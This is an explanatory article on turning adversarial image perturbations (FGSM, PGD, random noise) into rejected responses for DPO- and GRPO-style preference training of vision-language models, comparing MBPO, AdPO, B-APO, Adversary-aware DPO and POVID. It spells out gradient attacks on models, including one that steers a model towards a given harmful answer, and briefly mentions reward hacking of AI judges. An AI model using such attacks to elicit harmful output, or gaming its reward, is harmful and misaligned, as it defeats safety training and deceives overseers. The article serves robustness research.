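# Adversarial perturbations as a source of negative examples in preference learning for language models

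## What are negative examples and adversarial perturbations?

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. After a long first stage of training on text, developers adjust the model so that its answers suit the people who will use it. One way to do this is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one preferred (or "chosen") and one dispreferred (or "rejected"). Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, which is the negative example. The term "negative example" also covers an altered input, such as a damaged image, on which a method scores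 a response.

Adversarial perturbations come from a different field, the study of how image classifiers fail. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from the model itself, that makes the model's output wrong. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network that recognises a panda in a photograph labels it a gibbon after a change that no viewer would notice.

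To make a negative example with a perturbation, researchers alter the model's input, record the worse answer that follows, and use that answer as the dispreferred half of a pair. The alteration can be random or guided by the model's gradient. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) and *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) both use the gradient, with models that accept images as well as text.

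### The preference pair and the DPO loss

Much of this work trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss function that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older and more cumbersome procedure. The older procedure assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

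$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers fit a separate reward model to human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the ideal result of that second step has a known form, and that one can turn the formula round and express the reward through the language model:

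$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $\rho(x,y)$ compares the probability of the response under the language model $\pi$ with its probability under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses that nobody can afford to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is the DPO loss:

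$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response ("w" for winning), and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one ("l" for losing). $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio just defined, with $\pi$ replaced by $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained, whose parameters are $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference model. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. Logarithms are natural.

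Suppose training has made the preferred response about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of +2, and the dispreferred response about one twentieth as probable, a log-ratio of −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss is $-\log 0.622$, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so training has lowered the loss on this pair.

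DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as any other pair with a margin of 5, so the loss can fall without the preferred response becoming more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the dispreferred one falling further. Some of the lost probability then goes to responses that appear nowhere in the preference data. The choice of negative matters a good deal because much of DPO's effect is to lower probabilities.

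The strength of this push varies because the gradient of the loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The pair above has a weight of 0.38. If the model had moved the wrong way, with −3 for the preferred response and +2 for the dispreferred one, the weight would be 0.62. Once training has raised a pair's margin to 5, its weight is below 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

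In the DPO derivation, $Z(x)$ cancels only if both responses answer the same input. Liu, Gui and colleagues score the preferred response on the clean image and the dispreferred response on the altered one, so strictly there are two different $Z$ terms, and their loss leaves both out. The loss may still work well as a training objective, but it no longer follows from the Bradley-Terry model as ordinary DPO does.

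Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simple to run. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model write several responses to one question and gives each a reward. It weights each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which favours responses with above-average rewards. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, GRPO needs no second network to estimate the expected reward.

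### Where dispreferred responses come from

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the starting model writes two responses to each prompt and people choose the better one. The rejected response is the negative example. Other models have since largely replaced the human judges. According to Lambert, in most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods, a frontier model rates responses from a range of models, and its ratings determine which responses are preferred and which are rejected.

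Developers have not settled on which models should write the responses. Lambert describes the view, which he associates with the Tülu 3 models of late 2024, that some responses must come from the model being trained, so that the loss acts on text this model would actually produce. According to a later view, the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than their origin. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. These rejected responses are already manufactured negatives, because the developers deliberately used a weaker model to write them.

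The most obvious reason to manufacture negative examples is cost. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that human annotation is expensive, and that feedback from AI judges is hard to verify and open to reward hacking, in which training exploits flaws in the scoring without improving the answers. Lambert adds that AI judges are biased; GPT-4, for example, is known to give higher ratings to longer responses and to responses that resemble its own.

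Manufacturing negatives also gives the developer some control over the kind of mistake they contain. Two responses sampled from the same model may differ in tone, length and many other ways, and neither may contain the fault the developer wants to remove. For models that see images, a fault of particular interest is reliance on the language prior, the tendency to answer from what the text training makes likely rather than from the picture. If the developer damages the picture and asks the question again, the model has less visual information and is more likely to guess, and its guess can serve as the rejected response. That response also comes from the model being trained, which fits the first of the two views above.

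Nobody has judged these pairs, so some may be mislabeled. A damaged picture may still show enough for a correct answer, and the training data then contains a false negative, a correct response marked as dispreferred. How often this happens depends on the perturbation, which is one reason some negatives are more useful for training than others.

### Perturbations that follow the gradient

The gradient of a function gives the rate at which its output changes as each input changes. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to change the image so that the loss rises.

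The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is the correct output, $J$ is the loss, and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down.

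Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient of the loss is 0.5 for the first and −0.2 for the second. A small increase in the first pixel raises the loss, and a small increase in the second lowers it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM adds 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second, which raises the loss by about $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.07$. This figure is approximate because the gradient describes the loss exactly only for infinitely small steps. If the two signs were chosen at random, the change would be about +0.07, +0.03, −0.03 or −0.07 with equal probability, and zero on average.

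This difference is much larger for a full image than for two pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the sign method shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so if all the weights were equal in size, the aligned change would be nearly 400 times as large as the typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their attack drove the error rate of one network to 89.4 percent.

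They also compared training on gradient-based perturbations with training on random noise, possibly the first direct comparison of the two. After training on FGSM images, this kind of network had an error rate of 17.9 percent on such images. The error rate on FGSM images was 86.2 percent after training with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at every pixel, and 90.4 percent after training with noise drawn uniformly from the range between. So noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection. The test favours gradient-based training because it used the same attack as that training, and the experiment involved a small digit classifier and no preference pairs.

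The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any input value. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often state the budget in 255ths. A budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. The budget for the digits above was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty. A perturbation with a large budget may do more damage simply because it is large, so comparisons between gradient-based perturbations and noise are hard to interpret unless both have the same budget.

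FGSM takes one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its purpose is speed, not the best possible perturbation. The standard refinement is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on robust networks:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

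$L$ is the loss again, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ the size of one step, normally smaller than the budget. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, here all those within $\epsilon$ at every pixel, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. With a budget of 8 and a step of 4, a pixel that starts at 100 and is pushed upwards each time goes to 104, then 108, then 112, and the projection returns it to 108. The gradient is recomputed at each step, so the path can bend where the loss surface bends. (The name speaks of descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

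PGD finds a good perturbation, but not necessarily the best one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found perturbations that were far apart but had tightly clustered losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The finding comes from small classifiers and may not hold for language models, but it is a fair reason to treat PGD as the default. PGD takes more compute than random noise, which requires no passes through the network, because each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass.

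Mądry and colleagues used these images for adversarial training, which one can write as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. The network thus learns to give the right answer on the altered image. Preference learning can also use the altered image to produce wrong answers that the model is trained to reject.

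### Targeting and targeted attacks

Two similar expressions need keeping apart here. "Targeting" means choosing where or in which direction to perturb, as against perturbing at random. A "targeted attack" is an attack that forces one particular output, such as the label "gibbon", whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the two forms of FGSM side by side:

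$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big) \quad \text{(targeted at } t\text{)}$$

An untargeted attack follows the gradient away from the correct output $y$, while a targeted attack follows it towards a chosen wrong output $t$. The attacks of Liu, Gui and colleagues and of Liu, Xiong and colleagues are untargeted. They steer the image away from its original meaning, or from the correct response, without specifying what the model should output instead. This makes them useful for generating negative examples, because nobody has to write the wrong answer in advance.

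### Why pixels take small changes and words do not

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder is a separate network, often taken from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. It typically cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that describe what the patches show. A projection layer converts these vectors into the format of the language model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent tokens. The language model then receives the converted vectors alongside those of the question and writes its answer one token at a time. Liu, Gui and colleagues note that developers often train only the projection layer and leave the encoder unchanged to save computation, so the finished model can inherit the encoder's weaknesses.

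Every step from the pixels to the probability of an answer is a smooth calculation, or nearly smooth. A single backward pass can therefore compute, for every pixel, how the probability of the correct answer would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Pixel values are stored as whole numbers, but there are 256 of them in order of brightness, and a step from 100 to 101 is tiny.

Tokens, unlike pixel values, have no meaningful order. Each is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and entries 4,021 and 4,022 may be unrelated. A token therefore can't be changed by a small amount, and even the smallest possible edit, replacing one token with another, can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Embeddings can be changed slightly because they consist of real numbers, and one can compute a gradient for them just as for pixels. But the perturbed vector generally falls between the embeddings of vocabulary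 entries and doesn't correspond to any word a person could type.

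## How does a gradient-guided perturbation produce a dispreferred response?

Three preference-learning methods perturb images with PGD, but they use it to optimise different objectives and use the resulting images differently. Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization (MBPO), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, uses the perturbed image only to make the model write a bad answer, then discards it and trains on the original. AdPO, by Liu, Gui and colleagues, keeps the perturbed image in the training data and scores the rejected text on it. *Adversary-Aware DPO*, by Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), perturbs the input inside the loss. Its training pairs already include a rejected response, so the attack creates no new negative.

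### Choosing answers that depend on the picture

MBPO begins with a public dataset of images, questions and answers, and the dataset's answers become the chosen responses. Some of these answers hardly depend on the image. A model can say that a banana is yellow without looking at the photograph, and an attack on the photograph would probably leave that answer unchanged. To find answers that do depend on the image, Liu, Xiong and colleagues compute a score called image information gain:

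$$\text{IIG}(y,q,I) = \log p_\theta(y \mid q, I) - \log p_\theta(y \mid q, I_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $I$ the image, and $I_{\text{blank}}$ an all-zero image of the same size. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −20 with the image and −35 with the blank one. Its gain is $-20 - (-35) = 15$, so the image makes the answer $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times as probable. If "yellow" has log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5 respectively, its gain is only 0.2.

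The formula sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. A 200-token description that gains 0.1 per token therefore scores 20 and outranks a five-token answer that gains 3 per token, which scores 15. As a result, the ranking may favour long answers as well as visual ones.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 60,000 examples from the MMSeed-163K dataset, excluding multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and kept the 10,000 with the highest gain. They computed the gain with Qwen2-VL-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, and then trained the larger Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Scoring with the smaller model saves computation, but it assumes that if an answer depends on the picture for the small model, it also does for the larger ones.

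### Attacking the image and sampling a new answer

The next step is to run PGD on each selected image, with the negative log-probability of the chosen answer $y_w$ as the loss:

$$I^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(I^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(-\nabla_I \log p_\theta(y_w \mid q, I^{t})\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves the pixels in the direction that makes the chosen answer less probable, within the budget $\epsilon$. In the example above, the answer's log-probability starts at −20. If the attack lowers it to −35, the altered image supports the answer no better than a blank image would. The attack can also lower it further.

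Liu, Xiong and colleagues take 20 steps of 4/255 each. They don't state the budget, even in the appendix, where they vary the number of steps (5, 10 or 20) and the step size (2/255, 4/255 or 8/255). If the budget didn't limit the change, a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step would end up 80/255 from its starting value, nearly a third of the full range, which a viewer would easily notice. The budget may be much smaller, but without the figure readers can't tell how the size of the attack compares with that of the random noise they use as a control.

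The model then answers the same question from the altered image, and this new answer $y_l$ becomes the rejected response. In one example, the question is what the dog in the image is doing. The chosen answer is that the dog is sticking its head out of a car window and licking its nose. Given the altered image, Qwen2-VL-7B answered that the dog appeared to be riding in a stroller or a special carriage for dogs, enjoying a walk along a residential street. This answer is fluent and addresses the question, but it gets the vehicle wrong. MBPO does not check whether a sampled answer is wrong, so some rejected responses may be correct.

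Finally, Liu, Xiong and colleagues pair both answers with the original image, so the training example consists of $q$, $I$, $y_w$ and $y_l$. The altered image is not used again. On the clear photograph of the dog, training raises the probability of the car-window answer and lowers that of the stroller answer.

The chosen answer comes from the dataset and the rejected one from the model being trained, so they may differ in style and length as well as in accuracy. This is a weakness of the construction because the model could lower its loss partly by matching the dataset's style and length, without making better use of the image.

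### From rewards to advantages

MBPO does not use the DPO loss. Liu, Xiong and colleagues adapt GRPO and treat each pair as a group of two responses, with a reward of 2 for the chosen one and 0 for the rejected one. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is also 1, which gives the advantages

$$A_w = \frac{2-1}{1} = +1, \qquad A_l = \frac{0-1}{1} = -1$$

The choice of 2 has no effect here. Rewards of 1 and 0, or of 10 and 3, would also give +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. (Some software divides by one less than the number of values when it computes the standard deviation. The advantages would then be about +0.71 and −0.71.)

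For one pair, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \in \{w,l\}} \min\Big(s_j A_j,\; \operatorname{clip}(s_j,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_j\Big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad s_j = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid q, I)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid q, I)}$$

The ratio $s_j$ compares the current probability of an answer with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a recent copy of the model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$ with the nearer limit. If $c$ is 0.2, the first term stops raising the chosen answer's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering the rejected answer's probability once it falls to 0.8 times its old value. The second term, with weight $\beta = 0.1$ here, is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures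 how much one probability distribution differs from another.

DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. In MBPO, the advantages stay at +1 and −1 however well the model has learned the pair, so only clipping and the KL penalty restrain training.

The same objective also covers about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions with unaltered images. For each question, the model writes 16 answers during training, and a program gives a reward of 2 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. In one example, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered a question about a tennis player's shot seven times out of 16. The average reward was therefore 0.875, and the formula gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.13 and each wrong one about −0.88. Because training includes these unperturbed questions, the results of the full method do not measure the effect of the adversarial negatives alone.

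### Does the wrong answer come from the language prior?

Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute their negatives to the attack removing the visual information behind the correct answer, which leaves the model to rely on its language prior. However, PGD searches for any image that makes the correct answer improbable, so it may find one that gives the encoder misleading evidence, much as the altered panda looks like a gibbon to a classifier. The dog in the stroller fits either explanation. If misleading evidence causes the mistake, training the model to avoid that mistake may do less to reduce its reliance on text.

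*B-APO* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, targets the language prior directly. It first hides the image from the reference model and records the probabilities the model gives to its outputs, which the paper calls the language-only prior. It then perturbs the image's vectors, after the projection layer, to bring the output of the model being trained closer to this prior. This is a targeted attack whose target is a distribution rather than a single sentence. The method samples the rejected answer under the perturbation and, as in MBPO, pairs it with the clean input. A second attack perturbs the question's embeddings to induce the opposite fault, in which the model describes the image without answering the question.

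Zhao and colleagues also check the answers before training on them. They keep a language-biased answer only if

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q, I_{\text{mask}}) > \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q, I) + \tau$$

where $I_{\text{mask}}$ stands for the hidden image and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5. This is image information gain in reverse. MBPO selects chosen answers that the picture makes much more probable, while B-APO keeps rejected answers that the picture makes less probable. An answer with a log-probability of −40 with the picture and −38 without it passes the test, since its gain is −2. An answer with −40 and −41 fails, even if it is wrong.

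If the reference model assigns an answer a higher probability without the image than with it, that is evidence that the answer reflects the language prior. Such an answer is probably also wrong, but the test does not establish this, because the reference model may misread the clean image and therefore assign the wrong answer a higher probability with the image than without it.

### Scoring the rejected text on the altered image

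Liu, Gui and colleagues designed AdPO to make vision-language models robust to attacks on images, so they need altered images in the training itself. Their attack aims at the image encoder and ignores the answer:

$$I_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|I' - I\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \big\|\phi(I') - \phi_{\text{org}}(I)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi(I)$ is the features the encoder outputs for an image, and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the encoder from before training. PGD searches within the budget $\epsilon$ for the image whose features are furthest from those of the clean image. Liu, Gui and colleagues take 10 steps with a budget of 2/255. At the beginning of training, PGD has to start from a slightly randomised image, because both the distance and its gradient are zero at the clean image.

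This attack requires no question or correct answer, so the images need no labels. Its gradient does not pass through the language model. The model being trained describes both the clean image and the altered one in reply to a prompt such as "What is the content of the image?" Its description of the clean image becomes the preferred response $y_w$, and its description of the altered image becomes the dispreferred response $y_l$. Because the model writes both responses, they are likely to be closer in style than the two answers in an MBPO pair.

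The first part of the loss resembles DPO, except that the two responses have different images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I_{\text{adv}}, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I_{\text{adv}}, q)}\right)\right]$$

PIO stands for preferred image optimization. This term makes the wrong description less probable on the altered image, but it does not specify what should replace it. Liu, Gui and colleagues add that preference training on images and text can also go wrong in another way, when the model learns which text is better and ignores the image. For both reasons they include a second term, adversarial image optimization (AIO), which raises the probability of the clean description on the altered image:

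$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \operatorname{sg}(p_t)\log p_t\right], \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid y_w^{<t}, I_{\text{adv}}, q)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PIO}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{AIO}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token of the clean description, given the tokens before it and the altered image. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training treats the factor as a constant. Liu, Gui and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

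Liu, Gui and colleagues added the factor $\operatorname{sg}(p_t)$ in the version published at ICLR 2026. Their first version, from April 2025, used the plain sum of $-\log p_t$, which gives every token the same weight. With the factor, a token with probability 0.9 has 90 times the weight of a token with probability 0.01. They made the change because plain supervised training tends to overfit. But the term now has little effect where an attack has made the correct words very improbable, which is arguably where the model needs the most correction.

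Liu, Gui and colleagues do not assume that the rejected description is always wrong. They argue that if the preferred and rejected samples are indistinguishable, there is no preference to learn and the model does not change. This is true in ordinary DPO, because two identical responses to the same input have identical gradients, which cancel. In AdPO the inputs differ, so the gradients need not cancel. If the attack failed and the model described both images in the same, correct words, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIO}}$ would make the correct description less probable on the altered image, the opposite of the method's purpose.

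The AIO term has the opposite effect, which is probably stronger. At the start of training the margin is zero, so the PIO term pushes down the log-probability of each token on the altered image with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The AIO term pushes it up with a weight equal to the token's probability, so the net push is upward for every token with a probability above 0.05. False negatives therefore seem less dangerous in AdPO than the PIO term alone would suggest, because the AIO term counteracts it and not because the loss ignores them.

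### Altering the input inside the loss

Weng and colleagues want vision-language models to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has altered the image. Their paper shortens Adversary-aware DPO to ADPO, which is easily confused with AdPO. They assembled 200 harmful requests with images, where the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful. Both responses exist before the attack begins, and the attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful one most probable:

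$$\delta^* = \underset{\delta \in \Delta}{\arg\max}\; \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid I + \delta, q)$$

$\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. This is a targeted attack: it starts with a particular wrong answer and searches for an image that makes the model produce it. MBPO's attack only lowers the probability of the chosen answer, without specifying which wrong answer should replace it.

Training has two stages. In the first, Weng and colleagues prepare the reference model by standard adversarial training, with the safe response as the correct output. To keep the model useful, they add a second loss on 500 examples of ordinary questions. They weight this loss by 30 for LLaVA-1.5 and by 0.6 for LLaVA-1.6.

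In the second stage, they train the final model with a modified DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I+\delta^*, q)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_w \mid I, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I+\delta^*, q)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_l \mid I, q)}\right)$$

$\pi_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarially trained reference model. The model being trained scores both responses on the perturbed image, while the reference model scores them on the clean one. To lower the loss, the model being trained has to prefer the safe response on the perturbed image more strongly than the reference model does on the clean image.

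Suppose the reference model gives the safe response a log-probability of −30 and the harmful one −50 on the clean image. The model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model, but on the perturbed image its log-probabilities are −34 and −40. The log-ratios are −4 and +10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $-0.4 - 1.0 = -1.4$. The loss is about 1.62 and the weight on the pair is 0.80. On a clean image, the same model would have a margin of zero, a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. A stronger attack gives the pair more weight in the loss. Weng and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ for LLaVA-1.6 but 0.01 for LLaVA-1.5. With the smaller value, the margin in this example would be −0.14 and the weight 0.53.

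The $Z$ term from the DPO derivation still cancels here, unlike in AdPO, because the trained model is given the same perturbed image for both responses and the reference model is given the same clean image for both. The derivation holds if we interpret the penalty for drifting as keeping the model's behaviour on the perturbed image close to the reference model's behaviour on the clean one. Weng and colleagues also tried perturbing the language model's internal activations instead of the pixels, with the same loss.

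### What the three uses teach and what they cost

| Method | What the attack aims for | Source of the rejected text | Image under the chosen text | Image under the rejected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | Make the chosen answer less probable | The model's answer to the altered image | Original | Original |
| B-APO, image side | Bring the output closer to what the model gives without the image | The model's answer under the perturbation | Original | Original |
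| AdPO | Move the encoder's features | The model's description of the altered image | Original, and altered in the AIO term | Altered |
| Adversary-aware DPO | Make the given rejected response more probable | The dataset | Altered | Altered |

MBPO and B-APO train the model only on unperturbed images. From their adversarial pairs, the model can learn that an answer it would give when the visual evidence is missing or misleading should be improbable when the evidence is present. Neither loss rewards a correct answer to a perturbed image, so any added robustness would be a side effect.

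AdPO trains the model on altered images, but Liu, Gui and colleagues update only the image encoder and leave the language model unchanged. Although the encoder can learn to produce more stable features, the language model's tendency to guess from text remains. AdPO is therefore less suited to reducing reliance on the language prior than its resemblance to MBPO might suggest.

Adversary-aware DPO trains a model to avoid the dispreferred responses in its dataset under conditions set by the attack. The method suits cases where developers already know what a bad response looks like, as with harmful requests. It can't find new kinds of error because none of its steps generates them.

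The methods also do their computation at different stages. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attack 10,000 images with 20 steps each, for a total of 200,000 forward and backward passes through a model with seven billion parameters. They can do this once, before training. Training took about three hours on four H100 processors, though it is unclear whether that includes the attacks. The drawback of preparing negatives in advance is that they reflect the initial model's mistakes, some of which may no longer be typical of the model by the end of training.

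Zhao and colleagues generate negatives throughout training. This keeps the negatives current, but every batch requires an attack and a newly sampled answer for each kind of bias. To reduce the computation, they use one-step FGSM for the first two epochs (passes through the data) and three-step PGD for the last two, and they reuse perturbations for similar inputs. They trained on eight A100 processors.

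Each step of AdPO's attacks takes less computation because it passes only through the encoder. The sampling and the loss still require a language model, so Liu, Gui and colleagues train the encoder with a small 450-million-parameter model and then move it into larger ones. They report that this makes training about as efficient as earlier methods that used no language model.

Adversary-aware DPO saves the compute that sampling would take, but each attack runs through the whole model, and Weng and colleagues repeat it at every training iteration. With ten PGD steps, for instance, an iteration would need about eleven forward and backward passes, while ordinary DPO needs one. The small dataset limits the total. If each example is attacked once per epoch, 200 examples over two epochs for the reference model and five for the final one require 1,400 attacks. Weng and colleagues report at least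 768 GPU-hours on two A40 processors for all their experiments, but they give neither the number of PGD steps nor the budget, so the compute needed for a single training run is unknown.

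## How do random noise, cropping and masking produce negatives?

In early 2024, before MBPO and AdPO appeared, researchers were making negatives by adding noise to photographs. Others have since cropped images or blanked out parts of them. The hard part is choosing how much to damage the image. Developers using PGD can track the probability of the correct answer as it falls, but those adding random noise have to pick a strength and see what the model writes.

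### Adding noise until the model guesses

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, introduced POVID, which makes dispreferred responses in two ways. In its first stage, GPT-4V rewrites the correct answers of 17,000 examples so that they contain plausible errors, such as an object that often appears in similar scenes. The second stage adds negatives made with noise. The noise follows a formula from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step:

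$$I(k) = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; I + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\eta$$

Here $I$ is the image, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\xi_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the number of steps $k$ grows. At $\bar\xi_k = 0.75$, for example, the formula multiplies the image by about 0.87 and the noise by 0.5. Zhou and colleagues use 500 steps.

At each position, the model receives the noisy image and the preceding words of the preferred answer, and its most probable next token becomes the dispreferred token. In one example, the text so far mentions a knife and the correct next word is "plate". Under moderate noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate", which Zhou and colleagues attribute to words that often occur together in the training data. Because each prediction follows the preferred text, not the model's own earlier predictions, a wrong word can't affect later ones, and the two responses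 overlap heavily. The model produces these tokens during training, so they reflect its current mistakes.

Like AdPO, POVID scores the preferred response on the clean image and the noise-based response on the noisy one, so it can make a correct word less probable on the noisy image. POVID has no equivalent of AdPO's AIO term to offset this effect.

Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured the share of its image descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image. The share was 66.8 percent before training, 50.4 percent after training with noise alone, 39.6 percent with GPT-4V's errors alone, and 31.8 percent with both. Noise alone helped less than GPT-4V's errors alone, but the comparison may be uneven, since in the full method the first stage, which uses GPT-4V's errors, lasts three epochs and the noise stage lasts one. Noise alone slightly lowered the score on POPE, a set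 of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, from 85.9 to 85.2.

A month later, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, described BPO, which adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that CLIP outputs rather than to the pixels. For a picture of a bear, they found that as the noise grew, "bear" became less probable while "person", "man" and "woman" became more probable and finally overtook it. This is only one picture, but it shows the model relying more on its language prior as the visual evidence weakens.

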